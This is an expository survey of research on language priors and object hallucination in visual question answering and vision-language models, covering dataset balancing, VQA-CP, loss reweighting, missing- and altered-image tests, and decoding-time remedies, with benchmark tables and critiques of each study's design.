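Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not stop a model from guessing answers from the questions alone. Suppose a dataset has 100 questions beginning "Is there a clock", of which 98 have the answer "yes", and 100 beginning "Is the man flying", of which 98 have the answer "no". Each answer is correct 100 times, but a model that reads only the questions can still be right 98 per cent of the time. Reading the question reduces the answer's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from 1 bit to 0.14 bits. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried to balance P(A | Q), the distribution of answers given the question, instead of P(A), the overall distribution.

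They did this in three steps:

1. For each image, a program found the 24 most similar images in the dataset, using features from an image classifier.
2. A worker saw these images with the original question and answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new image had to show a woman.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became the correct one.

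Zhang and colleagues had already balanced the clip-art questions by having workers edit the scenes. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers could not edit photographs this way at the time, so Goyal and colleagues had to balance their questions with existing pictures.

The new dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. The entropy of the answers within each question type rose by 56 per cent on average. But for 22 per cent of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24. In about 9 per cent of cases, the new image had the same answer as the original image.

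The gaps matter because workers often failed when the alternative was rare, as with a banana that is not yellow, so some of the strongest associations stayed in the data. Pairing also leaves some answers to open questions more common than others. For example, a photograph of tennis might be paired with one of baseball, and these two sports were still the most common answers to "what sport" questions after balancing, though less dominant than before.

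### Separating balance from more data

Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the old data and on the balanced data. The column headings in the table give the training data first and the test data second.

| Model | Old, old | Old, balanced | Balanced (same size), balanced | Balanced (full size), balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| Simple image model | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 | 51.62 |
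| HieCoAtt (attention) | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |
| MCB (attention) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The best model, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA competition. With the same training, its accuracy fell from 60.36 per cent on the original test to 54.22 per cent on the balanced test. The balanced test includes the old images as well as the new ones, so this average implies an accuracy of about 46 per cent on the new images.

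Replacing the unbalanced training data with the same amount of balanced data raised MCB's score by 1.86 points, and roughly doubling the amount of balanced data raised it by another 3.06. Balance alone accounts for less than two-fifths of the total gain. The question-only model gained almost nothing from balance (0.07 points) but 1.54 points from the extra data, which shows that a larger dataset can help even a model that never receives an image. The experiment does not include a model trained on twice as much unbalanced data, so it does not show whether the extra examples helped because they were paired or only because there were more of them.

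Most of the drop from 60.36 to 54.22 most likely came from guesses that no longer worked. The question-only model lost 6.81 points, which can't be due to harder images because it doesn't see them, and the other three models lost a similar amount, between 6.14 and 6.84. Harder images could still account for some of the drop. Workers chose each new image from among those most similar to the old one, so the pairs are harder to tell apart, and a model with weak vision would do worse on them even without a language prior.

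The gain from balance was also uneven. With the same amount of training data, MCB improved from 70.40 to 74.89 on yes-or-no questions and from 31.61 to 34.69 on questions about numbers, but fell from 47.90 to 47.43 on all others. This fits how pairing works. A successfully paired yes-or-no question has one answer of each kind, so a model gains nothing by guessing from the question alone, whereas open questions still have popular answers.

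Pairs also allow a stricter score that counts a question only if the model is right about both images. HieCoAtt answered both correctly for 13.5 per cent of pairs after training on the old data and 17.7 per cent after training on balanced data. The share of pairs for which it failed to distinguish the images, giving the same answer for both, fell from 59.9 to 49.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' clip-art experiment isolates the effect of balance better, because their balanced training set was slightly smaller than the unbalanced one. It also shows what balance costs:

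| Test of their best model | Unbalanced training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 79.20 | 72.80 |
| Balanced test | 68.08 | 74.65 |
| Both scenes of a pair right | 9.84 | 34.73 |

Balanced training made the model more accurate when the usual answer is wrong and less accurate when it is right, as in the surfboard example. The rise from 9.84 to 34.73 per cent is large, and extra data can't explain it. However, clip-art is far easier to recognise than photographs, so these models may have had more usable visual information than they would have had with photographs.

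*NaturalBench* (2024) applied the paired design to newer models. People answered correctly for both images on 94.6 per cent of its questions, OpenAI's o3 on 73.4 per cent and GPT-4o on 64.4 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Many models tended to give one answer, such as "yes", whatever the image showed.

The researchers then checked whether the models ranked the two images correctly. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the image where "yes" is correct and 0.7 for the image where "no" is correct. It answers "yes" both times, but it has detected the difference. When the researchers adjusted the threshold for each pair to force two different answers, GPT-4o's score rose from 65 to 94 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's from 39 to 86. Guessing would score 50 under this adjustment. This suggests that in many failed pairs the model had the visual information it needed, but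 a preference for one answer outweighed it. The adjustment is not a usable remedy, because it requires knowing that the two answers differ.

### VQA-CP: different answers in training and test

In VQA v2, the test questions follow the same statistics as the training questions, so any remaining priors still help a model answer them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data so that these priors would mislead a model. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made one version from each of the two VQA datasets.

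The training and validation questions were pooled, then grouped by their opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" was in the same group as "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the dog question with the answer "black" was in a different group. A program assigned each whole group to either training or test, so the same combination of opening words and answer never appeared in both.

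To help models learn the words they would need, the program also kept a list of words that occurred in the test groups but not yet in the training groups, and repeatedly added to the training set the group that contained the most words from this list. It stopped once the test set held about a third of the data, and put the remaining groups in the training set. In the version made from VQA v2, 99 per cent of the words in the test questions also appear in training questions. The most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

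| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Simple image model | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| SAN (attention) | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB (attention) | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The first row would be zero if annotators always agreed. SAN, a widely used model, lost as many points as the question-only model. Harder images probably don't explain these losses, because the program grouped the data by question and answer regardless of how the images looked. This makes VQA-CP a cleaner test than the captioning experiments with unfamiliar pairs of objects.

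On yes-or-no questions, MCB's score fell from 77.91 to 41.01 per cent. If it were merely bad at interpreting images, it would have scored about 50 per cent, as if guessing, so its training must have biased it towards the wrong answer. On questions whose answers were neither numbers nor yes or no, MCB fell only from 51.76 to 40.57 per cent, while the question-only model fell from 27.20 to 7.11. MCB must therefore have used the image for many of these answers.

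VQA-CP is also a harsh test. In the version made from the original dataset, the usual answer to questions beginning "Is there a" is "no" in training and "yes" in the test, and every model's accuracy on them dropped by about 70 per cent. If "no" is almost always right after those words, training does very little to make a model check the image. The low score shows that models learn such a rule when the data allow it, but it is weaker evidence of how they would behave with more varied data. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that VQA-CP also does not pair individual questions with images that contradict the prior. Later methods designed for VQA-CP score much higher. *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports 71.33 per cent, for example, but critics suspect that some of these methods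 exploit the way the test was built.

### Pretrained transformers

The models in the table learned to answer questions almost entirely from the VQA data. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a newer design and broader training would help, using two transformers, ViLBERT and ALBEF. Most versions first trained on 3 million to 14 million captioned images, then on the VQA questions.

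All versions still scored 21.8 to 25.6 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2. For an ALBEF model that writes its answers, pretraining on 14 million images raised the VQA-CP score from 36.6 to 49.6 and the VQA v2 score from 61.4 to 72.1, so the gap narrowed only from 24.8 to 22.5 points. For a version that picks from a fixed list of answers, the gap widened from 23.9 to 25.1 points. An older design without this pretraining but with a specific correction for language priors had a gap of only 9.9 points.

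Pretraining therefore made the models better at the task but not much less sensitive to a change in the usual answers. One likely reason is that every version finished its training on the same skewed questions. The result is better evidence about that final training stage than about any prior the models acquired from captions.

Some of the errors were hallucinations in the sense used here. After training on another question-answering dataset, ViLBERT sometimes answered "helmet" when asked what a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing to protect his head. The answer prior may have caused this, but the question also wrongly presupposes that he was wearing head protection.

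How much the language prior matters in current vision-language models depends heavily on the questions. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues scored each answer by how strongly the question's wording pulled it towards the answer the model would give without the image. Across nine models, on images that contradict common sense, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 83.5 per cent of the time. For one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure on yes-or-no questions from VQA v2 was 64 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers expected this weaker result because a model can get ordinary questions wrong in many other ways.

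### Language priors as class imbalance

Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, argue that the problem is an instance of class imbalance, a familiar difficulty in machine learning. Many VQA models choose from a fixed list of answers, treating each answer as a class, and a few answers dominate each type of question. In the paper's invented example, "2" is the answer to 80 per cent of "how many" questions and "4" to 4 per cent.

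To see how this affects training, they froze a trained model and examined its mistakes on the training questions. The loss was much larger when the model gave a rare answer in place of a common one than when it did the reverse. Wrongly answering "2" therefore added little to the loss, and training did little to correct it. They found a similar pattern in face recognition and image classification, neither of which involves language. On this account, the tendency to answer "2" need not be explained by language, and would arise in any classifier trained on such lopsided data.

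This explains how the prior arises more than it competes with the idea that a prior causes errors. It does suggest a different remedy. Instead of collecting new images, Guo and colleagues gave each answer a weight in the loss:

weight = (questions of this type with other answers) ÷ (questions of this type with this answer)

For "2" the weight is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and for "4" it is 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24. Multiplying each answer's share by its weight gives a total influence of 0.20 for "2" and 0.96 for "4", so the rare answer counts for more than the common one. A smoothing step reduces this difference but does not reverse it. A model trained this way should do well on VQA-CP, where the common training answers are usually wrong, and worse on ordinary data.

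UpDn, a popular VQA model, improved from 38.80 to 47.09 on VQA-CP v2 but fell from 62.07 to 55.50 on VQA v2. Part of its gain came from a second component that discouraged answers of the wrong type, such as "yes" to a "how many" question. LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, received only the new weights, yet it gained more on VQA-CP (51.78 to 66.40) and lost less on VQA v2 (73.06 to 69.76).

Reweighting the original data raised LXMERT's score on VQA-CP by 14.62 points without adding any images or new information about their content. A large gain on that test is therefore weak evidence that training on altered images has improved a model's visual perception, unless it also outperforms simple reweighting.

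## Tests of current models with missing or altered images

The models that failed on VQA-CP had learned their answers from one skewed set of questions. Vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 were trained on far more text and images, and outsiders usually cannot inspect or rearrange that data. Researchers therefore remove the image, cover or alter part of it, or reword the question, and check whether the answer changes as it should. In these tests, many answers still match what is typical rather than what the image shows. The share varies widely by subject, and in one benchmark it ranged from 15 to 85 per cent of GPT-5's answers about altered images.

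### Descriptions of images that aren't there

For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose a picture, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent these to models with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then checked each response for a mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty. A response with neither counted as a "mirage".

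The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, they produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the mirage rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

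These descriptions are hallucinations in the sense used here, because no input supports them. Their details can only have come from the text and what the model learned in training. But the model may answer at all because it accepts the question's premise that an image exists. The mirage rate was lower in the companies' chat apps, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" raised it again. The rate therefore partly measures how readily a model accepts the user's premise, which is weak evidence of how it treats an image it does have.

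*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates, from 57.3 to 75.0 per cent, across 14 models in tests that included blank and unrelated images. A separate program that compared the question with the image before releasing an answer cut the rate to 7.5 per cent, so most of the mismatches were easy to detect. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested training that targets this failure on ten base models and found that the remaining errors occurred mainly where the right and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

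### Right answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six image and video benchmarks, with and without the pictures. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average when they had no pictures. For individual benchmarks the figure ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, and it was highest for medical ones. For three benchmarks, the paper gives enough detail to work out the scores behind these ratios:

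| Model (2025) | MicroVQA (microscopy), without → with images | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), without → with | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 → 63.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 49.6 → 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 → 61.5 | 43.9 → 65.5 | 47.9 → 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 → 68.8 | 37.9 → 77.8 | 44.6 → 81.0 |

The ratio overstates how much the models could work out from the text, because it includes correct answers reached by chance. Guessing at random among MedXpertQA-MM's five options would score 20 per cent. GPT-5.1 kept 67 per cent of its score on that benchmark without the images, but this falls to 52 per cent if 20 points are subtracted from its scores with and without the images.

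The paper also states that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. The table contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. It may have relied less on text cues, or it may have declined to answer more often when the image was missing.

A correct answer without the image shows that the answer can be guessed from the question, but the model may still use the image when it has one. Testing whether the model ignores the image requires questions where the guess is wrong.

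Asadi and colleagues produced such a set by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1 per cent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, so it was clearly using them. On MicroVQA it scored 15.4 per cent, no better than picking at random. This could mean that it kept relying on guesses from the text, or that the microscope images were too hard for it.

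The deleted questions weren't all flawed, either. If three models guessed independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of the questions.

A small text-only language model provides better evidence that the wording of the questions reveals the answers. The researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over ten per cent higher than radiologists on average. Like the question-only networks in the previous section, it had learned how the dataset's questions relate to their answers.

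GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. With this instruction, its score was lower in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model reasons cautiously from the question's explicit content when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it has an image. They acknowledge that they did not test this mechanism. They made this comparison with only one model, and the instruction also required it to write out its reason, which may itself have affected the score.

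The result still matters for building benchmarks, because developers often look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess, and this method would miss some of them.

### POPE and damaged images

POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests object hallucination with questions such as "Is there a surfboard in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent, so always answering "yes" scores 50 per cent. The absent objects come from three lists:

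- **Random:** any object that is not in the image.
- **Popular:** absent objects that are common across the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** absent objects that most often accompany the ones present, such as a surfboard for a beach photograph without one.

If a model makes more errors on the adversarial list than on the random list, co-occurrence is probably affecting its answers. As with captions, though, the model may have learned the association from pictures rather than words.

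*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, from LLaVA-1.5 (2023) to Qwen3-VL (2025), on POPE. The models scored 94 to 98 per cent with intact images and 50 to 57 per cent without images, so POPE's answers, unlike those of the medical benchmarks, are hard to guess from the text.

The models did surprisingly well with damaged images. Deleting three-quarters of the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and the smallest Qwen3-VL model by only about three points. But the encoder has already mixed information between areas of the picture, so the remaining vectors may still contain information about the missing areas. Blacking out three-quarters of the picture itself left accuracy at 76 to 81 per cent.

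A model could reach even that score without guessing. If it says "yes" only when it can recognise the object, and 56 per cent of the objects remain recognisable, it gets all the absent objects right and 56 per cent of the present ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 78 per cent. POPE accuracy can stay high because the questions require little visual detail.

The paper's edits to the object itself are more informative. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", the researchers blacked out the object's exact outline, then blacked out a whole box around it, and finally replaced the object with an unrelated one. The table shows how often four of the models still answered "yes":

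| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3 8B (2025) | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (2025) | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |

A black silhouette of a chair still looks like a chair, so the second column is weak evidence of hallucination. The last column is stronger evidence, although "yes" would still be correct if the photograph contained a second chair.

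Without an image, the models had little preference between "yes" and "no". After the replacement, they leaned further towards "yes", so the question's wording alone can't explain these answers. The rest of the scene must have contributed, as when a dining table suggests a chair. This supports co-occurrence as a cause, whether the models learned it from text or from images.

Lan and colleagues also gave the models "unknown" as an answer option. Six of the seven never chose it when the image was missing. When the image had heavy visual noise, Gemma 3 chose it 78 per cent of the time and the largest Qwen3-VL model 81 per cent. These two models were apparently better at detecting a noisy image than a missing one.

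### Familiar subjects with one thing changed

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of well-known subjects, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and an extra row to chessboards. They then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Human reviewers removed unclear images.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from early 2025. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05 per cent accuracy on the altered pictures, and 75.70 per cent of their answers there were the familiar but wrong ones.

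| Altered subject | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.12% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces on a board | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | 50.87% |

The overall average combines different problems. The illusion questions include unaltered pictures, and a guess has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. The grids are new patterns that no model could have memorised, yet 43.45 per cent of the answers about them matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A language prior doesn't explain this bias towards a pattern in the image. For the other five subjects, where a memorised fact could mislead the model, average accuracy was only 9.2 per cent.

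Poor vision is unlikely to be the main reason for the errors on animals, since a simple classifier recovered the leg counts from the encoders' output 95.26 per cent of the time. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points, which suggests that associations with the name also contribute.

Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14 per cent, and cut the share of familiar wrong answers by 40.58 points. So only about half of the familiar wrong answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones, and the rest by other wrong numbers. The background seems to have triggered the memorised answer, but many models still could not count the parts once it was removed.

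These memorised facts create much stronger expectations than the word pairings that captioning models learn. Chickens have two legs in nearly every text and photograph, whereas many beach photographs have no surfboard. A model could have learned to expect two legs from pictures as well as text, and rebalancing pairs of objects in captions would not change that. The expectation is also usually sensible, because an apparent third leg in a real photograph is far more likely to be a shadow or a second bird. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent on the benchmark, so they found some of the changes hard to notice too.

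Later results vary by subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compared original and altered images in five areas:

| Area | GPT-5 (2025), original → altered | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.2 → 15.1 | 84.1 → 19.5 |
| Whether something is present | 97.1 → 57.7 | 88.8 → 62.3 |
| Fashion | 67.8 → 44.3 | 55.5 → 42.6 |
| Medicine | 60.8 → 31.5 | 47.6 → 41.5 |
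| Industry | 72.6 → 85.1 | 77.7 → 67.3 |

In counting tests, 84.5 per cent of GPT-5's answers to the altered images gave the usual number. On industrial images, it did better on the altered versions than on the originals. A very low score on extra legs and stripes therefore does not reliably predict how often a model will overlook something unexpected elsewhere.

Newer models score higher on the older tests. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3 per cent on Vo and colleagues' benchmark. This figure may include yes-or-no questions that the 17.05 per cent average leaves out, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. On ViLP, whose images contradict text-based guesses, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 70.3 per cent, compared with 66.17 per cent for GPT-4o in 2025.

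The same researchers built a harder benchmark, SABRE-Prior, which includes chairs with five legs, toasters in place of laboratory microscopes, and questions about the contents of closed boxes. Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 17.8 and 31.3 per cent on it.

These scores are low partly because of how the benchmark was built. The researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly, and questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others. Some parts also required four correct yes-or-no answers in a row. The benchmark shows that such failures still exist in 2026, but its scores do not measure how common they are. The prompts also asked for an immediate short answer. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning, up to about 40 per cent, and then fell. This is only a correlation, and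 models may reason for longer about harder questions.

### Changing the question and keeping the image

For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images with a question for each, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions per image. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about details in the image, and Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone. Since the image stays the same, the researchers attribute differences in accuracy to how much the wording helps a model guess.

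All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) fell from 64.6 per cent on the original questions to 31.6, and Phi-4 Multimodal (2025) from 49.8 to 10.0. The paper says that open models scored only 10 to 16 per cent on these questions, but its results include 42.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B (2026), the highest of any model.

This drop is weak evidence of reliance on text. The new questions are harder as well as differently worded, so even a model that always relied on the image could do worse on them. The researchers had told Gemini to make the questions "extremely challenging", and human reviewers had to correct 42.8 per cent of its answers to the image-only questions.

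By contrast, in their test without images, six open models answered only 5 to 9 per cent of the original questions correctly, compared with 40 to 69 per cent with the image. Most of the models' correct answers therefore depended on the image. The questions may be harder to guess than those in the medical benchmarks partly because many require the model to write an answer rather than choose from a list.

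The paper also tests a training remedy. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3.5-4B and trained it to make the better ones more likely. An answer earned 0.7 points for being correct and 0.3 for using the right format. They trained a separate version on each type of question, changing only the language part of the model. Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points on held-out questions of the same type.

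On 200 questions from other sources, 40 of them from ViLP, accuracy rose from 40.9 per cent to between 48.6 and 58.4 per cent. The model clearly became better at answering questions about images, but the paper gives no direct evidence that the model relied less on text. Showing this would require checking whether fewer of its errors matched its guesses without the image. Comparing the results with those from the same training on the original questions would show whether the new questions mattered.

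*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) rewords the text without changing its meaning or the correct answer. In one example, the model had to complete a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman was holding up to her face. From the text alone, the wrong word "nose" had a probability of 0.998. Rewording the text lowered this to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face" with the same image.

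This is close to a direct test of the surfboard example, because it weakens the prior without changing the visual evidence. The paper presents ten such cases, chosen to illustrate the effect, so they show that a prior can cause an error but not how often it does.

### Clear images and strong priors

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) measured how models combine the language prior with the image. They used images that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each model, they kept only the cases where it preferred the expected answer without the image. When given the image, eleven open models switched to the correct answer in 64 to 82 per cent of these cases. They kept the expected answer in the rest, roughly a fifth to a third.

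The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this formula:

log odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity of the image) − b × (strength of the prior) + c

Here a, b and c are fitted separately for each model. The strength of the prior is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the image. Both a and b were clearly positive for ten of the eleven models, so a clearer image or a weaker prior made the correct answer more likely. The two effects added in log odds, as they do when Bayes' rule combines a prior with visual evidence.

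LLaVA-1.5's accuracy depended mostly on the sharpness of the unexpected object. The model answered correctly in 78 per cent of cases when the whole image was clear and 38 per cent when it was heavily blurred. In the blurred images, sharpening only the unexpected object, typically about a tenth of the picture, raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, while sharpening an equal area elsewhere raised it by about 5. Making the object sharper than in the original photograph did not help, so better image quality cannot remove all the errors.

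Vankadaru and DuTell also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, three models from late 2026. All three followed the image more often when it was clearer. When the researchers cropped the picture to the unexpected object, the models kept the answer that matched the image in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 51 per cent for a random crop of the same size. Their answers therefore depended largely on the relevant object, even though it contradicted what a model would expect.

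In the open models, clarity and the strength of the prior together explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in which answer the model gave. Both affect the answer, but they poorly predict whether a model will get a particular image wrong.

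## How text overrides the image inside a model

The tests in the previous section changed a model's input and recorded its answer. With open models, researchers can also record the probability of every next word, read the numbers each layer computes, and alter those numbers as the model writes. The results suggest that text often outweighs visual information the model has already extracted. They also suggest that some errors start with the image, and that text can mislead a model in ways largely unrelated to co-occurrence in training data.

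### Measuring the image's influence on a word

To measure how much the image matters for a word, researchers run the model twice on the same prompt and the same earlier words, once with the image and once without. They then compare the two next-word distributions, often with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write P for the distribution with the image, Q for the one without it, and M for the average of the two:

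JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) ÷ M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) ÷ M(w)]

Each sum covers the whole vocabulary and measures how far one distribution is from the average. The result is 0 if the image changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no words in common.

Suppose "surfboard" and "clock" are the only candidates. If "surfboard" has a probability of 0.9 without the image and 0.1 with it, the divergence is 0.53. If the image raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the divergence is only about 0.01, even if the photograph clearly shows a surfboard. A low divergence can mean either that the model made little use of the image or that the text and the image supported the same word.

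*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses a more targeted version that blurs only the part of the image the question is about. Across six models and several benchmarks, the answer stayed the same for 40 to 97 per cent of samples, even when the encoder's output contained enough information for a simple classifier to detect the blur. An unchanged answer is not always a fault, since a blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog.

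### The image's influence falls during a caption

*Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* computed the divergence for each word of captions written by the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. In the one caption it plots, the divergence was high for objects named near the start and dropped sharply after about the first fifth of the text. The paper then split 100 captions at that point. The later part had a much lower average divergence and about ten times the hallucination rate. This matches the 2018 finding that wrong objects tend to come late in captions.

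Some of the drop would occur even in a model that used the image perfectly. The run without the image still includes the words already written, and those words depended on the image. Once a caption has mentioned a stove and a fridge, the text alone makes kitchen objects likely, so the two distributions move closer together. The comparison also uses only two groups of words, so it can't show whether hallucination follows the divergence closely or merely rises over the same stretch of text.

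### Visual contrastive decoding

If text pulls a model towards the wrong word, one possible remedy is to subtract the text's contribution while the model writes. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed running the model on the clear image and on a copy covered in visual noise, then combining the two scores for each word:

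new score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with noisy image

Each score is the logarithm of a word's probability, up to a constant. Leng and colleagues set α to 1. The method penalises words that remain likely when the image is hard to read. In their example, adding noise to a picture of a black banana made "black" less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely. To avoid promoting absurd words, the method excludes any word that, given the clear image, is less than a tenth as likely as the most likely word.

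The subtraction doesn't actually remove the prior. Suppose that the noisy image leaves only the prior, and that the score with the clear image is the prior plus the visual evidence. Then:

(1 + α) × (prior + evidence) − α × prior = prior + (1 + α) × evidence

When α is 1, the prior keeps its full weight and the visual evidence counts twice. In the surfboard example, the odds of "surfboard" over "clock" fall from 60 × 1/20 = 3 to 60 × 1/400 = 0.15, or nearly 7 to 1 in favor of "clock". This correction suits a model that gives the image too little weight, but it would make the error worse if the encoder had mistaken the clock for a surfboard.

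Leng and colleagues reported that the method raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 7.4 points on POPE's yes-or-no questions. Their baseline drew each word at random according to its probability, so some of the gain may have come from excluding unlikely words rather than from the contrast between images. The method helped much less with long captions, lowering LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs only from 50.0 to 48.6 per cent in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*. It kept the divergence higher than in ordinary captions, but not enough to prevent a sharp fall after the opening words.

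### Checking one object at a time

The same researchers tried removing the earlier text instead. After the model writes a caption, a program gives it the image again with the instruction "Describe any element of the image with only one word or phrase." The program then checks how likely the model is to answer with each object from the caption. No part of the caption precedes the answer, so a phrase such as "broccoli and a" can't make "fork" more likely.

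This check gave a randomly chosen real object a higher score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one 85 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5). The figure was 69 per cent for the probabilities from the original captions and 68 per cent for CLIPScore, which uses a separate model to rate how well an object's name matches the image.

The researchers used the check in two ways that require no training. In the first, the model writes ten captions and the program keeps the one whose objects have the highest average score. In the second, the model writes three captions, the program deletes every sentence containing a low-scoring object, and the model merges the remaining sentences.

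| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIRs | LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIRi | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CHAIRs | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caption | 50.0 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 9.9 |
| Best of ten captions | 28.8 | 7.3 | 16.6 | 4.1 |
| Three captions, filtered and merged | 22.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 3.1 |

LLaVA-1.5's merged captions were slightly longer than its ordinary ones, so brevity does not explain the improvement. Merging captions without the filter increased hallucination, so the filter was responsible for the improvement. But making the filter stricter reduced the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 77.8 to 66.7 per cent.

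The filter also had an advantage on CHAIR because it looked for the same 80 kinds of object, and used the same synonyms, as CHAIR does. When LLaVA-1.5 had to identify the objects in its captions itself, hallucination still fell, but by less.

### Are later objects simply harder to see?

A caption usually starts with the main subject and moves on to the background. Later words may therefore name smaller or partly hidden objects, which a model would get wrong more often even if the text had no influence. The study did not compare objects of similar size or difficulty, so its tenfold rise could come from the text, the harder objects, or both.

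The one-word check partly answers this objection, because it could not have distinguished real from hallucinated objects so well unless the model had useful visual information for many of the errors. However, the instruction asks for only one thing, so a large dog will score higher than a cup in the background even if both are clearly visible. A caption's real objects include its main subject, which is rarely hallucinated, so some of the 0.85 may reflect this difference in prominence. The loss of real objects under a stricter filter is consistent with this. A fairer test would compare real and hallucinated objects of similar size at the same point in the caption.

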